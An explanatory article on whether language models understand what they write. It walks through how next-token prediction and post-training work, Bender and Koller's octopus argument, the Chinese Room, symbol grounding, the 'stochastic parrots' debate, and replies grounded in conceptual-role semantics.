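# Language models as "synthetic text extruding machines": whether fluent text carries communicative intent or understanding

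## How language models produce text, and what form, meaning and intent are

A language model is a computer system trained to predict pieces of text from the text around or before them. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use language models to produce fluent letters, essays, answers and software. Linguists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such a system understands these words or means anything by them. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the best-known skeptical argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They argued that a system that learns from text alone has access only to the form of language, and so has no way to learn what the text means. Bender, a linguist, and the sociologist Alex Hanna have since called language models "synthetic text extruding machines". Synthetic text is produced by running a language model, without a person composing it,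 and on their account readers supply whatever meaning it seems to have. Opponents reply that a system can learn a good deal about meaning from text, or that current models learn from more than text.

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her bus broke down and she missed a job interview, and it replies, "I'm so sorry, that must be frustrating. Would you like help writing to the interviewer?" A friend who wrote this would be sorry, or would at least want to seem so, and would be offering to help. Whether the chatbot means anything by the same words depends partly on how it produces them and partly on what it takes to mean something by words.

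### Predicting the next word

The earliest language models were tables of counts. In *ChatGP-why*, a lecture for a student conference, Bender (2023) traces them to the mathematician Claude Shannon in 1948 and sorts them by how much context they use. A unigram model records how often each word occurs in a collection of texts (a corpus). A bigram model records how often each word follows one given word, and a trigram model records how often it follows a given pair of words.

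A bigram model of a very small corpus fits on an index card. The corpus might be four sentences: "The dog chased the cat." "The dog chased the ball." "The cat chased the mouse." "The dog slept." Training the model means counting which words come after each word.

| After | Next word, with count | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| the | dog 3, cat 2, ball 1, mouse 1 | 3/7, 2/7, 1/7, 1/7 |
| dog | chased 2, slept 1 | 2/3, 1/3 |
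| cat | chased 1, end of sentence 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| chased | the 3 | 1 |
| ball, mouse, slept | end of sentence, 1 each | 1 |

Each probability is a count divided by the total for its row. To produce text, a program starts with "the", as every sentence in the corpus does, and draws the next word at random according to the first row. It then draws from the row for that word, and repeats this until it draws an end of sentence. One run might produce "The cat chased the ball", a grammatical English sentence that is not in the corpus and that nobody intended as a statement about a cat. The chance of producing it is 2/7 × 1/2 × 1 × 1/7, or 1 in 49.

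The same table makes "The dog chased the dog slept" twice as likely (2 in 49), because a bigram model uses only the previous word. A trigram model would rule that string out, since "chased the dog" never occurs in the corpus. But longer contexts cause another problem, because most sequences of more than a few words never occur in any corpus, however large, and plain counting gives all of them a probability of zero. Even the bigram table above gives "The mouse slept" a probability of zero.

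A neural network deals with this by replacing the table with a very large formula full of adjustable numbers, called weights. The input is the text so far, and the output is a probability for every item in the vocabulary. In Bender's description, training compares the network's prediction with the word that actually came next and, where they differ, adjusts the weights slightly. The error is usually measured as the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the right word, which is about 2.3 for a probability of 10 percent and about 0.7 for 50 percent. The task is called next-token prediction, where a token is a word or part of one.

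The network also represents each word as a list of numbers (an embedding), and words that appear in similar surroundings end up with similar lists. Given enough text, the list for "mouse" becomes similar to those for "cat" and "dog", and the network gives "The mouse slept" a reasonable probability even if nobody ever wrote it. The context can be very long. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on six openly published models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, trains first on stretches of about 8,000 tokens and later on about 512,000.

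The network's weights may hold more than information about which words tend to occur with which others. Training uses that information, but it defines only what counts as a good prediction and leaves open what the network has to represent to make one. In Digital Citizen's *Exploring AI with Emily M. Bender*, a podcast interview, Bender describes ChatGPT as a collection of this information, which comes close to calling the network just a better table. But she and Koller accept evidence that models pick up aspects of grammatical structure, which nobody wrote into the training task.

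For decades engineers mostly used language models to rank strings by plausibility, for example to choose between possible spelling corrections or transcriptions of a recording. In Bender's account, "generative AI" came from using such systems to produce the next word instead. In the Digital Citizen interview, she compares this to a game people played on early smartphones, where the player types "I'm sorry I'm late, I…" and then keeps pressing the middle suggestion.

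To produce a conversation, another program runs the model and writes the whole exchange as one document, with markers that distinguish the developer's instructions, the user's messages, the assistant's replies and the results from tools. After the woman's message about the bus, the program adds the marker that opens the assistant's turn, then runs the model one token at a time until it produces the marker that closes the turn. The user sees the new text as a reply, which the model has produced by extending a transcript in which one of the parties is a helpful assistant.

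Models learn to extend such transcripts from examples, which developers check with some care. The *K2-Horizon* team checks that every conversation in its later training data has its turns in a valid order. Much of that data comes from other companies' models, many of which call themselves Claude or ChatGPT in their reasoning, so the team also screens for the wrong name, which helps determine what the chatbot calls itself.

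### How developers make the systems of 2026

Large companies publish little about training. *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic's safety documentation for a June 2026 model, describes the training data as a proprietary mix of public internet material, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. *K2-Horizon* gives much more detail, so its largest model is the example here.

Pre-training comes first and takes most of the computing power. The model learns to predict the next token in 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in many languages. Much of this data is synthetic, and the team's pipelines produced roughly 10 trillion tokens for it. A middle stage continues the same prediction task on another 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text, including records of AI agents at work, in which a model issues commands and the results come back as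 text.

Then comes post-training, which shapes the text predictor for particular uses. The team trained five copies of the model by reinforcement learning, one each for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and following instructions. Here the model acts in some environment, such as a sealed-off computer, a search engine or a simulated user, and a verifier scores the result. The model makes several attempts at each task, and training compares them with one another. If attempt *i* gets the score rᵢ, its "advantage" is

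Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of all scores) / (standard deviation of all scores).

If one of four attempts succeeds (score 1) and three fail (score 0), the success gets about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training then makes the tokens in the successful attempt more probable and the tokens in the failures less probable. It leaves out tokens that came from the environment and discards any group whose attempts all scored the same, since there is nothing to compare. The team merged the five copies into one model and finished with more training on demonstrations of good behavior.

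Developers also train many chatbots on human ratings. People compare two replies to the same request and pick the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the chatbot to produce replies that the second model scores highly. Other chatbots learn partly from dialogues that people write for the purpose, and Bender mentions in the Digital Citizen interview that ChatGPT is one of these.

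Language models often take input other than text, too. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes models that process text, images and audio. One of the strongest current models reads detailed images and can manipulate environments in robotics, according to its product page, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) accordingly extends the term "large language model" to systems that process images and tool commands as well as language. It uses the term "harness" for the program that repeatedly calls the model and carries out its commands.

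Pre-training on text and code is text only, and so is the middle stage that continues it, because the model receives only strings and is scored only on predicting the next token. Training on demonstrations is a borderline case. The task is still to predict strings, but somebody has selected those strings as examples of what to do. Training on images or audio is not text only. Neither is training on human ratings or task rewards, even when the model's inputs are all text, because the training signal depends on what a person preferred or on whether something worked.

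This affects which systems the skeptical argument covers. Bender and Koller use "language model" for a system trained only to predict strings, and they say their argument doesn't cover systems whose training data specify more than form. By that definition, the finished K2-Horizon model is no longer a pure language model. The definition doesn't settle how much a system can learn about meaning from a single score at the end of a long task.

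### Form, standing meaning, intent and grounding

Bender and Koller use *form* to mean anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes, or movements of the mouth or hands. A *communicative intent* is what a speaker is trying to convey or achieve with an utterance. The conventions of a language fix an expression's *standing meaning*, which is what the expression contributes in every context where it is used.

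In an example near the beginning of Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), a builder calls out "Slab!" and his assistant brings him one. Wittgenstein's builders have only four such words, and he used them for other purposes, but suppose here that they speak ordinary English. The standing meaning of "slab" is something like "thick, flat piece of stone", which includes nothing about fetching. The builder's intent is that the assistant should bring him a slab. If someone shouts the same word as a load slips from the crane, the standing meaning is the same, but the intent is that everybody should jump clear.

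Bender and Koller put this in set notation. Let E be the expressions of a language, S the standing meanings and I the communicative intents. The conventions of English supply a relation C ⊆ E × S, which pairs "slab" with its standing meaning. They define meaning as another relation, M ⊆ E × I, which pairs each expression with the intents that speakers can use it to evoke. M pairs "Slab!" with at least two intents, the request and the warning. *Understanding* is recovering the intent *i* from the expression *e*. Since M can pair one expression with several intents, a listener starts from the standing meaning and works out the intent from the situation and from her guesses about the speaker's state of mind. Sometimes she has to infer a lot. In an example they borrow from the psychologist Herbert Clark, someone advises, "Never ask two China trips to the same party", and the listener has to see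 that a "China trip" is a person who has just been to China.

*Grounding* is a connection between words and something outside language, such as perception, action or other people. A builder's assistant who can tell slabs from beams and bring the right one has grounded the word "slab". That something need not be physical. Bender and Koller include bank accounts and computer file systems among the things that intents can be about, so a model that uses tools to delete the right file on request has dealt with something outside language.

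These are working definitions, as their authors acknowledge, and they are not neutral. Some philosophers think a word's meaning is at least partly its role among other words and inferences. Anyone who holds that view will think that defining M this way largely settles whether language models understand text before any argument is made.

The chatbot's "I'm so sorry" has a conventional meaning in English, whatever produced it. Whether the system has learned the relations C and M is a separate question from whether there is any intent behind this particular reply. In people, understanding the words and intending to communicate can occur separately. A tourist reading a greeting off a card intends to greet someone without knowing what the individual words mean, and an actor testing a microphone may understand every word of a sentence without trying to tell anybody anything.

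### The Chinese Room and the Chinese dictionary

Both questions are older than current language models. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the Berkeley philosopher John Searle discussed a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. When asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the program could answer no, though the story doesn't say. Searle wanted to refute the claim that a computer running such a program literally understands the story.

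Searle imagines himself locked in a room, knowing no Chinese. People pass him batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching some shapes with others and handing certain shapes back. He doesn't know that the people outside call one batch a story, another questions, and what he hands back answers. With practice and good enough rules, his answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's. Yet all he knows is that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". Searle argues that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so it doesn't understand the writing either.

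Critics most often object that although the man doesn't understand Chinese, the whole system does, including the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols. Searle answers that the man could memorize all of it and work outdoors, so that there was no system apart from him, and he still wouldn't understand a word. This answer is less decisive than Searle suggests, because he assumes that if memorized rules in the man's head amounted to understanding Chinese, the man himself would understand it. A defender of the objection will deny that. Searle also replies that the part of the man that handles Chinese knows nothing about hamburgers, but this comes close to restating his conclusion.

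In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Stevan Harnad argues that people can interpret a computer's symbols, but the interpretation is in their heads, as it is with the symbols in a book. He asks how it could belong to the system itself, and compares the problem to learning Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Each entry explains unknown characters with other unknown characters, so the learner never finds out what any of them mean. Harnad calls the task difficult for someone who already has a language. Codebreakers do manage something like it with ancient scripts, but they draw on a first language and knowledge of the world. He thinks it is impossible for someone learning Chinese as a first language from the dictionary alone. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) concludes that a reader must therefore learn at least some words by means other than definitions,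 and examines how large that starting vocabulary has to be.

Harnad proposed starting with the senses. A system would first form internal copies of what reaches its sensors, then learn to pick out the features that reliably separate horses from everything else, and attach the name "horse" to whatever has those features. He thought neural networks were natural candidates for learning the features. The system could then learn new words by description. For example, someone whose words "horse" and "young" are already grounded can learn "foal" from the sentence "a foal is a horse that is young".

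The two arguments differ over what would solve the problem. Searle holds that no program is enough, whatever its inputs, so adding a camera would not help. For Harnad, the missing piece is a connection to the senses. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Searle aimed his argument at neural networks as well as rule-based programs, while Harnad aimed only at rule-based programs and was hopeful about a solution. Harnad's argument doesn't automatically apply to language models, which are neural networks and don't meet his strict definition of a symbol system. His worry about learning from symbols alone does carry over, and *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) applies it to text in general, arguing that written words are as ungrounded as any other symbols.

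Bender and Koller cite both men and shift the question to learning. Searle grants that the rule book works and asks whether following it amounts to understanding. Bender and Koller observe that in a language model, the process that writes the rule book also has access only to form, and they think such a process cannot write one that works in every case. Their story of an octopus listening in on a telegraph cable is meant to show where such a rule book would fail. Searle stipulates that the man in his room passes every test, but they predict that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive one.

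## The argument that text alone gives no access to meaning

Bender and Koller's paper grew out of a long exchange on Twitter about whether a system could learn what language means from text alone. A blog post and a response to it set off the exchange in 2018. People sometimes call the exchange the Semantics Megathread, according to *To Dissect an Octopus*, a commentary on the debate. The paper came out in 2020 and won an award at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

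Researchers at the time were writing that models such as Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-2 could "understand" sentences or "comprehend" passages, and Bender and Koller thought this confused form with meaning. Some test results supported them. BERT did surprisingly well on a task about the reasoning behind arguments, but its score fell to chance when other researchers added items with one part negated, so that particular words no longer revealed the answer. A later model might do better on the new items, but Bender and Koller wanted a conclusion that would hold for every model. They argued that a system exposed only to form cannot, in principle, learn meaning. Papers that cite them often treat this limit as an ordinary defect that better training could fix, a misreading that Samuel Bowman criticizes in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021).

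### The premises

In numbered steps, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. To understand an expression is to recover the speaker's communicative intent by way of the expression's standing meaning.
2. Intents and standing meanings both involve something outside language. The intent behind "Open the window!" concerns a window, and a standing meaning needs an interpretation, such as a way of testing whether a sentence is true of a given situation.
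3. So understanding a language requires knowledge of the relations C (expressions to standing meanings) and M (expressions to intents).
4. A system trained only to predict strings receives expressions and nothing else.
5. Expressions alone, in any quantity, carry too little information for a learner to work out C or M.
6. Therefore such a system learns neither relation and does not understand the language.

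Bender and Koller also draw a conclusion about behavior, which needs one more premise.

7. People constantly form new intents about a changing world, and a system cannot keep responding well to them without C and M.
8. Therefore a system trained only to predict strings will eventually respond in ways that give it away.

Someone could question the definitions in the first three steps, but most of the dispute is about the fifth and seventh, which Bender and Koller support mainly with thought experiments.

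### The octopus test

Two English speakers, A and B, end up alone on separate islands. They type messages to each other on telegraphs that earlier visitors left behind, connected by an underwater cable. O, a hyper-intelligent deep-sea octopus, taps the cable and listens in. O knows no English and can't visit or see the islands, but he is very good at detecting statistical patterns. Over time he learns to predict how B will respond to A. He also notices that some words appear in similar contexts and may guess that they are more or less interchangeable. But he has never seen the things A and B talk about, so if someone put a coconut and a rope in front of him, he couldn't tell which was the "coconut".

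One day O gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A, pretending to be B. Bender and Koller ask whether A would notice. In the Turing test, a judge holds a written conversation and tries to tell whether the other party is a machine. Bender and Koller call their scenario a weak form of this test because A has no reason to suspect anything.

At first A and B mostly exchange small talk to pass the evenings. O may well succeed at this, because the messages are mainly social and the replies only need to be coherent.

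Then A invents a coconut catapult. She sends B detailed instructions for building one and asks how it went and what he would improve. O couldn't build one even if he had the means to do so underwater, because he doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to. But he may recognize the message as similar to earlier ones about mangos and nails, to which B often replied, "Cool idea, great job!" So O sends that. A may be satisfied with the reply, but on Bender and Koller's account this is because she alone gives it meaning.

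Finally, an angry bear chases A. She grabs some sticks and asks B how to make a weapon. O has no idea what she means, and no stock reply will help her. Bender and Koller write that O would fail the test here if A survived long enough to notice.

Bender and Koller also gave GPT-2 A's plea for help against the bear, and it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" When they rewrote the plea as a story in which a survivalist gives advice, one continuation included advice to punch the bear with a stick and then run to the store. They concluded that GPT-2 had learned which activities people mention near bears and sticks, without knowing what any of it meant. That is a fair description of the output, but a few continuations from one early model are weak evidence for a claim about all possible models.

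The bear example also tests several abilities at once. Bender and Koller say that solving A's problem takes reasoning and creative thinking as well as a mapping from words to things, so O could fail because he lacks any one of these. O has also listened to only two people, who may never have discussed weapons, whereas a language model's training text includes survival manuals.

### Java programs and photographs of dogs

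Bender and Koller therefore add two narrower tests. The first uses the programming language Java, where the difference between standing meaning and intent matters less. They take the meaning of a Java program to be a function from its inputs to its outputs. For example, if a program doubles a number and adds one, its meaning pairs 5 with 11, 6 with 13, and so on. Suppose someone trains a language model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work. The model gets only the code, without a compiler, compiled programs, or sample inputs and outputs. The test is to give the model a program and ask for the program's output.

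In the second test, the model trains on English text and also gets a very large collection of photographs, with nothing to connect the two. It must then answer questions about a new photograph, such as how many of the dogs in it are jumping. In another version, the model reads that Kim saw the picture and said, "What a cute dog!", and it must mark the cute part of the picture.

Bender and Koller call both tests ridiculous and "patently unfair", which is their point. A person who knows Java can work out what a program does, and a person who knows English can find the dog. They argue that the model can do neither because its training data contains no link between the strings and what they are about.

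Colleagues pointed out to Bender and Koller that unit tests complicate the Java case. Code on GitHub includes these tests, which are short pieces of code stating what output a program should give for a certain input. Bender and Koller accept that a system could conceivably learn the meaning of Java from them. But they say a developer would first have to equip the system to identify and interpret unit tests, and it would then have partial grounding in addition to form.

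This reply is weak because a unit test is just more text in the same files. A model trained on a line stating that the program gives 11 for 5 has to predict the "11" like any other token, whether or not the line is labeled as a test. It will predict such tokens better if its weights encode a way to compute the answer. English text contains similar material, such as worked sums and the answers at the back of a textbook. So either ordinary text already includes some grounding, or a system can learn some of what a program means from form, and neither option fits easily with the fifth premise.

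### More text, and what the network stores

Bender and Koller respond to the objection that there is an enormous amount of text to learn from. They say the amount makes no difference, because O can listen for as long as he likes. They also consider whether O could keep giving sensible replies without learning meaning. They answer that he would have to memorize infinitely many pairs of messages and responses, because people always have new things to say.

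This assumes that a system either knows what the words mean or has memorized the replies, but it could, for example, follow a general procedure instead. A pocket calculator does this when it gives the right answer to sums that nobody has entered before, and few people would say that it knows what numbers are. Even the bigram table for four sentences about dogs and cats could produce a sentence that wasn't in its corpus. To support the seventh premise, Bender and Koller would have to show that no procedure a system could learn from text would handle new situations well enough, and the point about memorization doesn't show this.

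Another objection is that a neural network's internal representations are a kind of meaning. Bender and Koller agree that these lists of numbers capture which words are similar, but they call similarity a weak reflection of meaning. O knows that "coconut" is like "mango", but this only enables him to reply "Cool idea, great job!" They argue that the representations cannot be standing meanings, since nothing interprets them, and cannot be intents, since they don't contain enough information to build a catapult correctly. The argument about standing meanings mostly restates the conclusion, but researchers can investigate how much information a network contains.

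Bender and Koller write that BERT has probably learned something about meaning, in the way that grammar captures something about meaning, and they look forward to finding out what it has learned. Summaries of their position often leave this out.

### From parrots to extruded text

The argument became famous through the phrase "stochastic parrots", which comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). In that paper, Bender, Gebru and colleagues mainly warned about the risks of building ever larger language models. Google fired two of them, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, and the paper became international news.

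"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" describes a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, according to probabilities "but without any reference to meaning". The paper calls such a system a stochastic parrot, where "stochastic" means involving chance. It argues that the generated text is not grounded in communicative intent, a model of the world or a model of the reader's state of mind, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener.

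The claim that a language model has no model of the world goes further than the 2020 paper. O might know a lot about how coconuts, ropes and catapults relate to one another without knowing which things these words stand for, and that knowledge would be a kind of model. Whether a network contains such a model depends on what training has put into its weights, and the premises about form don't settle that.

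In *🎯🦜*, the artist and writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026), a sympathetic reader, goes through the passage line by line. Salvaggio points out that much of the text on the internet consists of people sharing thoughts with somebody, so in one sense the training data is full of such sharing, but on this reading it lacks the intent behind the words. Salvaggio has the most trouble with the claim about the reader's state of mind, because an industry now adjusts these systems to suit an imagined reader.

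The phrase "stochastic parrot" soon came to mean many things. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, counts at least seven claims that people make with it. Some mean that a language model is just a more elaborate bigram table, which is false of neural networks. Others mean that its knowledge is fixed once training ends, that it has no goals, or that nobody can hold it to what it says. Evidence against one of these claims needn't count against another, and the post objects that critics who lose on one can move to the next without saying so.

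Mitchell (2026), who co-wrote the 2021 paper, rejects a common use of "stochastic parrot" in the title of her post *No, “AI” is not a Stochastic Parrot*. She writes that people associate fluent language with intelligence and so infer that language models are intelligent, and that the framing was meant to name this error. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* reports that she applies the phrase to language models and not to the larger AI systems that developers build around them.

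Bender began to prefer other terms. She used "synthetic text" in the title of her 2023 lecture, and "synthetic text extruding machine" became a regular phrase in her posts and on *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, her podcast with Alex Hanna. The podcast started in 2022 with what was meant to be a single livestream mocking a very long blog post by a Google researcher, but they needed several. Bender and Hanna brought this vocabulary to a general audience in *The AI Con* (2025), where they also use "text synthesis machines" and call systems such as ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E "synthetic media machines". They still use the parrot in the book as one of several joking substitutes for "AI", and note that it refers specifically to large language models.

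To make plastic pipe, an extruding machine melts pellets and forces the plastic through a shaped opening. The phrase "synthetic text extruding machine" compares training text to the pellets and a chatbot's reply to the pipe. The reply has the shape of something a person might say, but nobody has said it, and the machine would produce a condolence letter or a recipe in the same way. "Synthetic" adds that the product is a manufactured imitation, like synthetic leather. The newer phrase also avoids two problems with "stochastic parrot". Parrots have wants of their own, and they are best known for repeating things exactly, while language models mostly produce new combinations.

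The two phrases also differ somewhat in meaning. "Without any reference to meaning" is a claim about what a model has learned, and further training could make it false. "Synthetic text extruding machine" describes how text is produced, and it applies to a chatbot after any amount of training, as long as no person writes the reply. Someone could therefore accept the newer phrase and still think the machine has learned a good deal about what words mean.

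In her post *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*, Bender (2026) says that "stochastic parrot" was always a description of language models, not a hypothesis about them, and that the argument about meaning is the one in the 2020 paper. She allows that models trained on both images and text may meet that paper's definition of understanding, though only in an extremely thin way.

### Whether the definition settles the conclusion

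If meaning is by definition a link to something outside language, a system that receives only language can seem incapable of understanding from the start. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) interprets the argument to mean that systems dealing only with form fail to understand by definition. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman gives the example of a hypothetical translation program that uses a rich internal model of the world to interpret every sentence. He writes that under the 2020 definition, the program would still be working without meaning if it had built that model from language alone.

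But M is a set of pairs, and under the definition a system that had the right pairs would understand, however it got them. Bender and Koller claim that a system cannot get them from text, but people often use effects to learn about things they can't observe. Astronomers, for example, have worked out the masses of unseen planets from the wobble of a star. Bender and Koller call the messages on the cable a projection of A and B's intents into linguistic form, so O observes an effect of those intents. The fifth premise therefore needs its own support.

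Suppose the people of an island say "kiv" on wet days and "dor" on dry days, and 70 percent of days are wet. An eavesdropper who can't see the weather hears "kiv" on seven days out of ten. On another island the meanings are reversed, and 70 percent of days are dry. The eavesdropper would hear the same thing there, so she can't tell which island she is listening to, however long she listens.

The same holds for a whole language. Let P(i) be how often speakers have the intent *i*, and P(e | i) how often they use the expression *e* when they have it. The frequency of each expression in the text is then

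P(e) = Σᵢ P(i) × P(e | i),

where the sum runs over all intents. If we swap two intents everywhere on the right-hand side, the terms come in a different order but add up to the same total. Text shows a learner only the left-hand side, so text alone can't tell her which of the two versions is correct. This is a real reason to accept the fifth premise, at least for a learner who starts with no expectations about the world. If the eavesdropper already knew that the first island was rainy and the second a desert, she could guess which was which.

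The same example suggests that the bear story is a weak test of whether O links words to things. The eavesdropper can still learn that "kiv" days tend to come in runs and that people stay indoors on them. If someone asks her in the islanders' language what people do on "kiv" days, she can answer correctly, whichever island it is. In the story, A also asks for an answer in words. An octopus who had learned how sticks, ropes and bears affect one another, without any idea which things these were, could send A good instructions and might save her life. The photograph test is a better test of the link because it requires matching words to something that isn't words.

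Bender and Koller therefore conclude both that a learner can't work out from text alone which things the words stand for and that a system trained only on text will sooner or later give bad answers. The first conclusion could be true even if the second is false.

The choice of definition still matters because it determines what counts as success. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) considers the view, which it attributes to Bender and Koller, that understanding requires a grasp of people's intents. On that view, oddly, a simple scripted dialogue program would understand language more fully than a language model that reads almost as well as a person. A flight-booking program connects "I need to get to Oslo" with the right intent, though only because a programmer listed the options in advance. Bender and Koller could answer that the program has only a tiny part of M, but then they would need a way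 to compare that part with a large amount of the knowledge they call a reflection of meaning. *The Singleton Fallacy* also objects that "intent" is too vague for a mathematical definition, and the 2020 paper does not specify what the members of the set I are.

Other theories of meaning would lead to other conclusions. The logician Gottlob Frege distinguished what an expression refers to from its sense, roughly the way it presents that thing. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but have different senses. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a model's representations can carry something like sense, even if a model trained on text has no access to what the words refer to. Bender and Koller defend their definition as the most general one they could find that still links language to something outside it. They add that without this link, "meaning"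 could turn out to be a deeper kind of grammar, which a system might well learn from form. That worry is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out views on which meaning includes both this link and the relations among words.

### Whether evidence could count against it

If "stochastic parrot" is a description, as Bender says, then researchers who set out to refute it by experiment may have misread it. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) treats the phrase as a hypothesis and tests models, including GPT-4o, on tasks resembling invented languages. Bender has a point that nobody wrote the 2021 passage as an experimental prediction, but a description can still be wrong. The claims that a model produces text "without any reference to meaning" and without a model of the world are each either true or false of that model.

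In 2020, Bender and Koller predicted that O would fail a "sufficiently sensitive test" and that its use of language would eventually diverge from that of someone whose words are grounded. They also asked GPT-2 to continue the phrase "Three plus five equals", and its answers included seven, six and ten. They wrote that getting this right was beyond GPT-2 and that they would argue it was beyond "any pure LM". Later models trained only on text do get it right, so this last prediction was wrong.

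This counts against the seventh premise but doesn't affect the fifth. The wrong answer about addition also doesn't refute the general prediction, because "sufficiently sensitive" and "eventually" set no definite limit. Whenever a model passes a test, a defender can say that the test wasn't sensitive enough. Bender and Koller come close to doing this in advance with machine translation. Some translation systems learn from separate collections of text in two languages, without translated pairs. Bender and Koller concede that if these systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, it would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they suggest that, if their argument is right, the surprising consequence would be that accurate translation doesn't require understanding.

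A commenter on *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* distinguishes descriptive versions of such claims from prescriptive ones. Evidence can refute the descriptive versions, while the prescriptive ones hold that language models cannot use language no matter what they do. The commenter thinks skeptics have moved toward prescriptive claims as models have improved. There is some truth to this, though the 2020 paper already contained both kinds.

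| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Text alone doesn't determine which things words stand for | A system that matches words to objects although nothing in its training connected them |
| A system trained only on text will eventually fail a sensitive enough test | Success on one hard new test after another would weaken it, but no single result would refute it |
| A model's text rests on no model of the world | Internal states that track a described situation and change the text when researchers alter them |
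| Understanding means recovering the speaker's intent | No experiment; it is a definition, and people can only argue about whether it is a good one |

Bender has sometimes claimed more than the 2020 argument supports. According to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, she told an audience at Harvey Mudd College in November 2024 that when a language model's output is correct, "that is just by chance". She compared asking a model for answers to consulting a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random replies. This is false as a statement about how often models are right, since a system that gets nearly every sum right isn't guessing. She may have meant that nothing in the training favors truth, which is close to correct for plain next-token prediction, where a popular falsehood is as good a target as a fact. But it isn't true of reinforcement learning in which a verifier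 rewards correct answers.

### Systems that learn from more than text

The fourth premise is false of systems like GPT-4 and Claude 3. GPT-2 learned only to predict strings, but these two also went through post-training, which usually adds information that the octopus never had. People still often apply the octopus test to every chatbot. *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (2024) takes it to be about systems like GPT-2, GPT-4 and Claude 3 alike, and van Duijn and colleagues present it as a test of large language models in general.

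Bender and Koller exempt even systems trained on reading-comprehension data from their argument, because that data specifies relations between pieces of text. They also said that a system could conceivably learn meaning if given the right additional data, such as dialogues with notes on whether each exchange succeeded, to the extent that the data represents people's intents. Developers now collect similar data when they ask people which of two replies is better. Models trained on captioned photographs get the link between words and images that the dog test withheld, and a model rewarded when its code passes a test learns something about what programs do.

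Salvaggio is less impressed by additions of this kind and thinks they don't change much at the level of meaning. A chatbot may look up whether a train has left the station, but the timetable reaches the model as text, and the model responds with more text. This argument seems right when the model only reads the timetable. It is less convincing when the model also books a seat and training rewards it for getting one on the right train, since the outcome then depends on more than how well the words go together.

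Bender's concession about images doesn't specify how thin "extremely thin" is. A caption can connect the word "dog" with pictures of dogs, but it shows little about why someone says "Nice dog" to a neighbor whose pet has just eaten his sandwich. Human ratings are closer to intent, since they show that a reply was what somebody wanted. But a rating is a single judgment on a whole reply, and it doesn't record what the person was trying to do. So a skeptic can still argue that these systems get only a small part of M from the additional training and almost everything else in them comes from text.

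If Harnad is right that a learner with some grounded words (words linked to the world) can learn others from descriptions, a fairly small amount of training on images and actions could give a model access to the meaning of many words that never appear in a caption. Bender and Koller's premises don't rule this out, because they concern a system that starts with no grounded words.

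## The replies that meaning can be had from text

Bender and Koller did not persuade everyone in their field. In a 2022 survey that van Duijn and colleagues cite, about half of the language-processing researchers thought that training on text alone could give a model some real understanding of language. People who hold this view have very different reasons, some of which conflict. Some think words can mean a great deal without referring to anything, while others think a model's words do refer.

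### Meaning as a place among other concepts

Suppose a girl grows up in a country that abolished paper mail before she was born. She has never seen a postage stamp, but she has read in old novels that people bought stamps and stuck them on letters, which the post office then delivered. She can work out that a letter without a stamp may not arrive, and that someone who peels off an unmarked stamp and uses it again is cheating. If she learns that shops began to take credit cards, she will assume people could buy stamps with them. Most of us would say she knows all or most of what "postage stamp" means.

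In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) point out that even people who have handled stamps all their lives can't have learned the concept from the objects alone. We would accept a stamp made of clear glass, a stamp larger than a house for mailing very large packages, or, among intelligent ants, a stamp that was a pheromone. These things have nothing in common except their connection with payment, letters and delivery. Philosophers call such connections a word's conceptual role, and Piantadosi and Hill think this role makes up most of a word's meaning. They treat reference, the link between a word and what it stands for, as one optional part of it. "Justice" has no object to point at, and nobody has seen an aphid-sized accordion, but both are easy to understand.

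They take a more exact case from physics, the equation f = m·a. A student can use it to work out that a force of 10 newtons accelerates a 2-kilogram cart at 5 meters per second squared, and a 4-kilogram cart at half that. The equation doesn't define any of its three terms, and few people can say what mass ultimately is. But it relates each term to the other two, and someone who knows many such relations can think usefully about forces.

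Text might contain these roles because people's concepts helped to produce it. Piantadosi and Hill compare recovering the roles from text to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. Bender and Koller had called the messages on the octopus's cable a projection of the speakers' intents into form. Piantadosi and Hill reply that a projection can keep more than it seems to, and cite a 1980 result in physics that a record of one changing quantity is sometimes enough to reconstruct the geometry of a system with several. For example, a record of a swinging pendulum's position also contains its speed, which can be calculated from two positions a moment apart.

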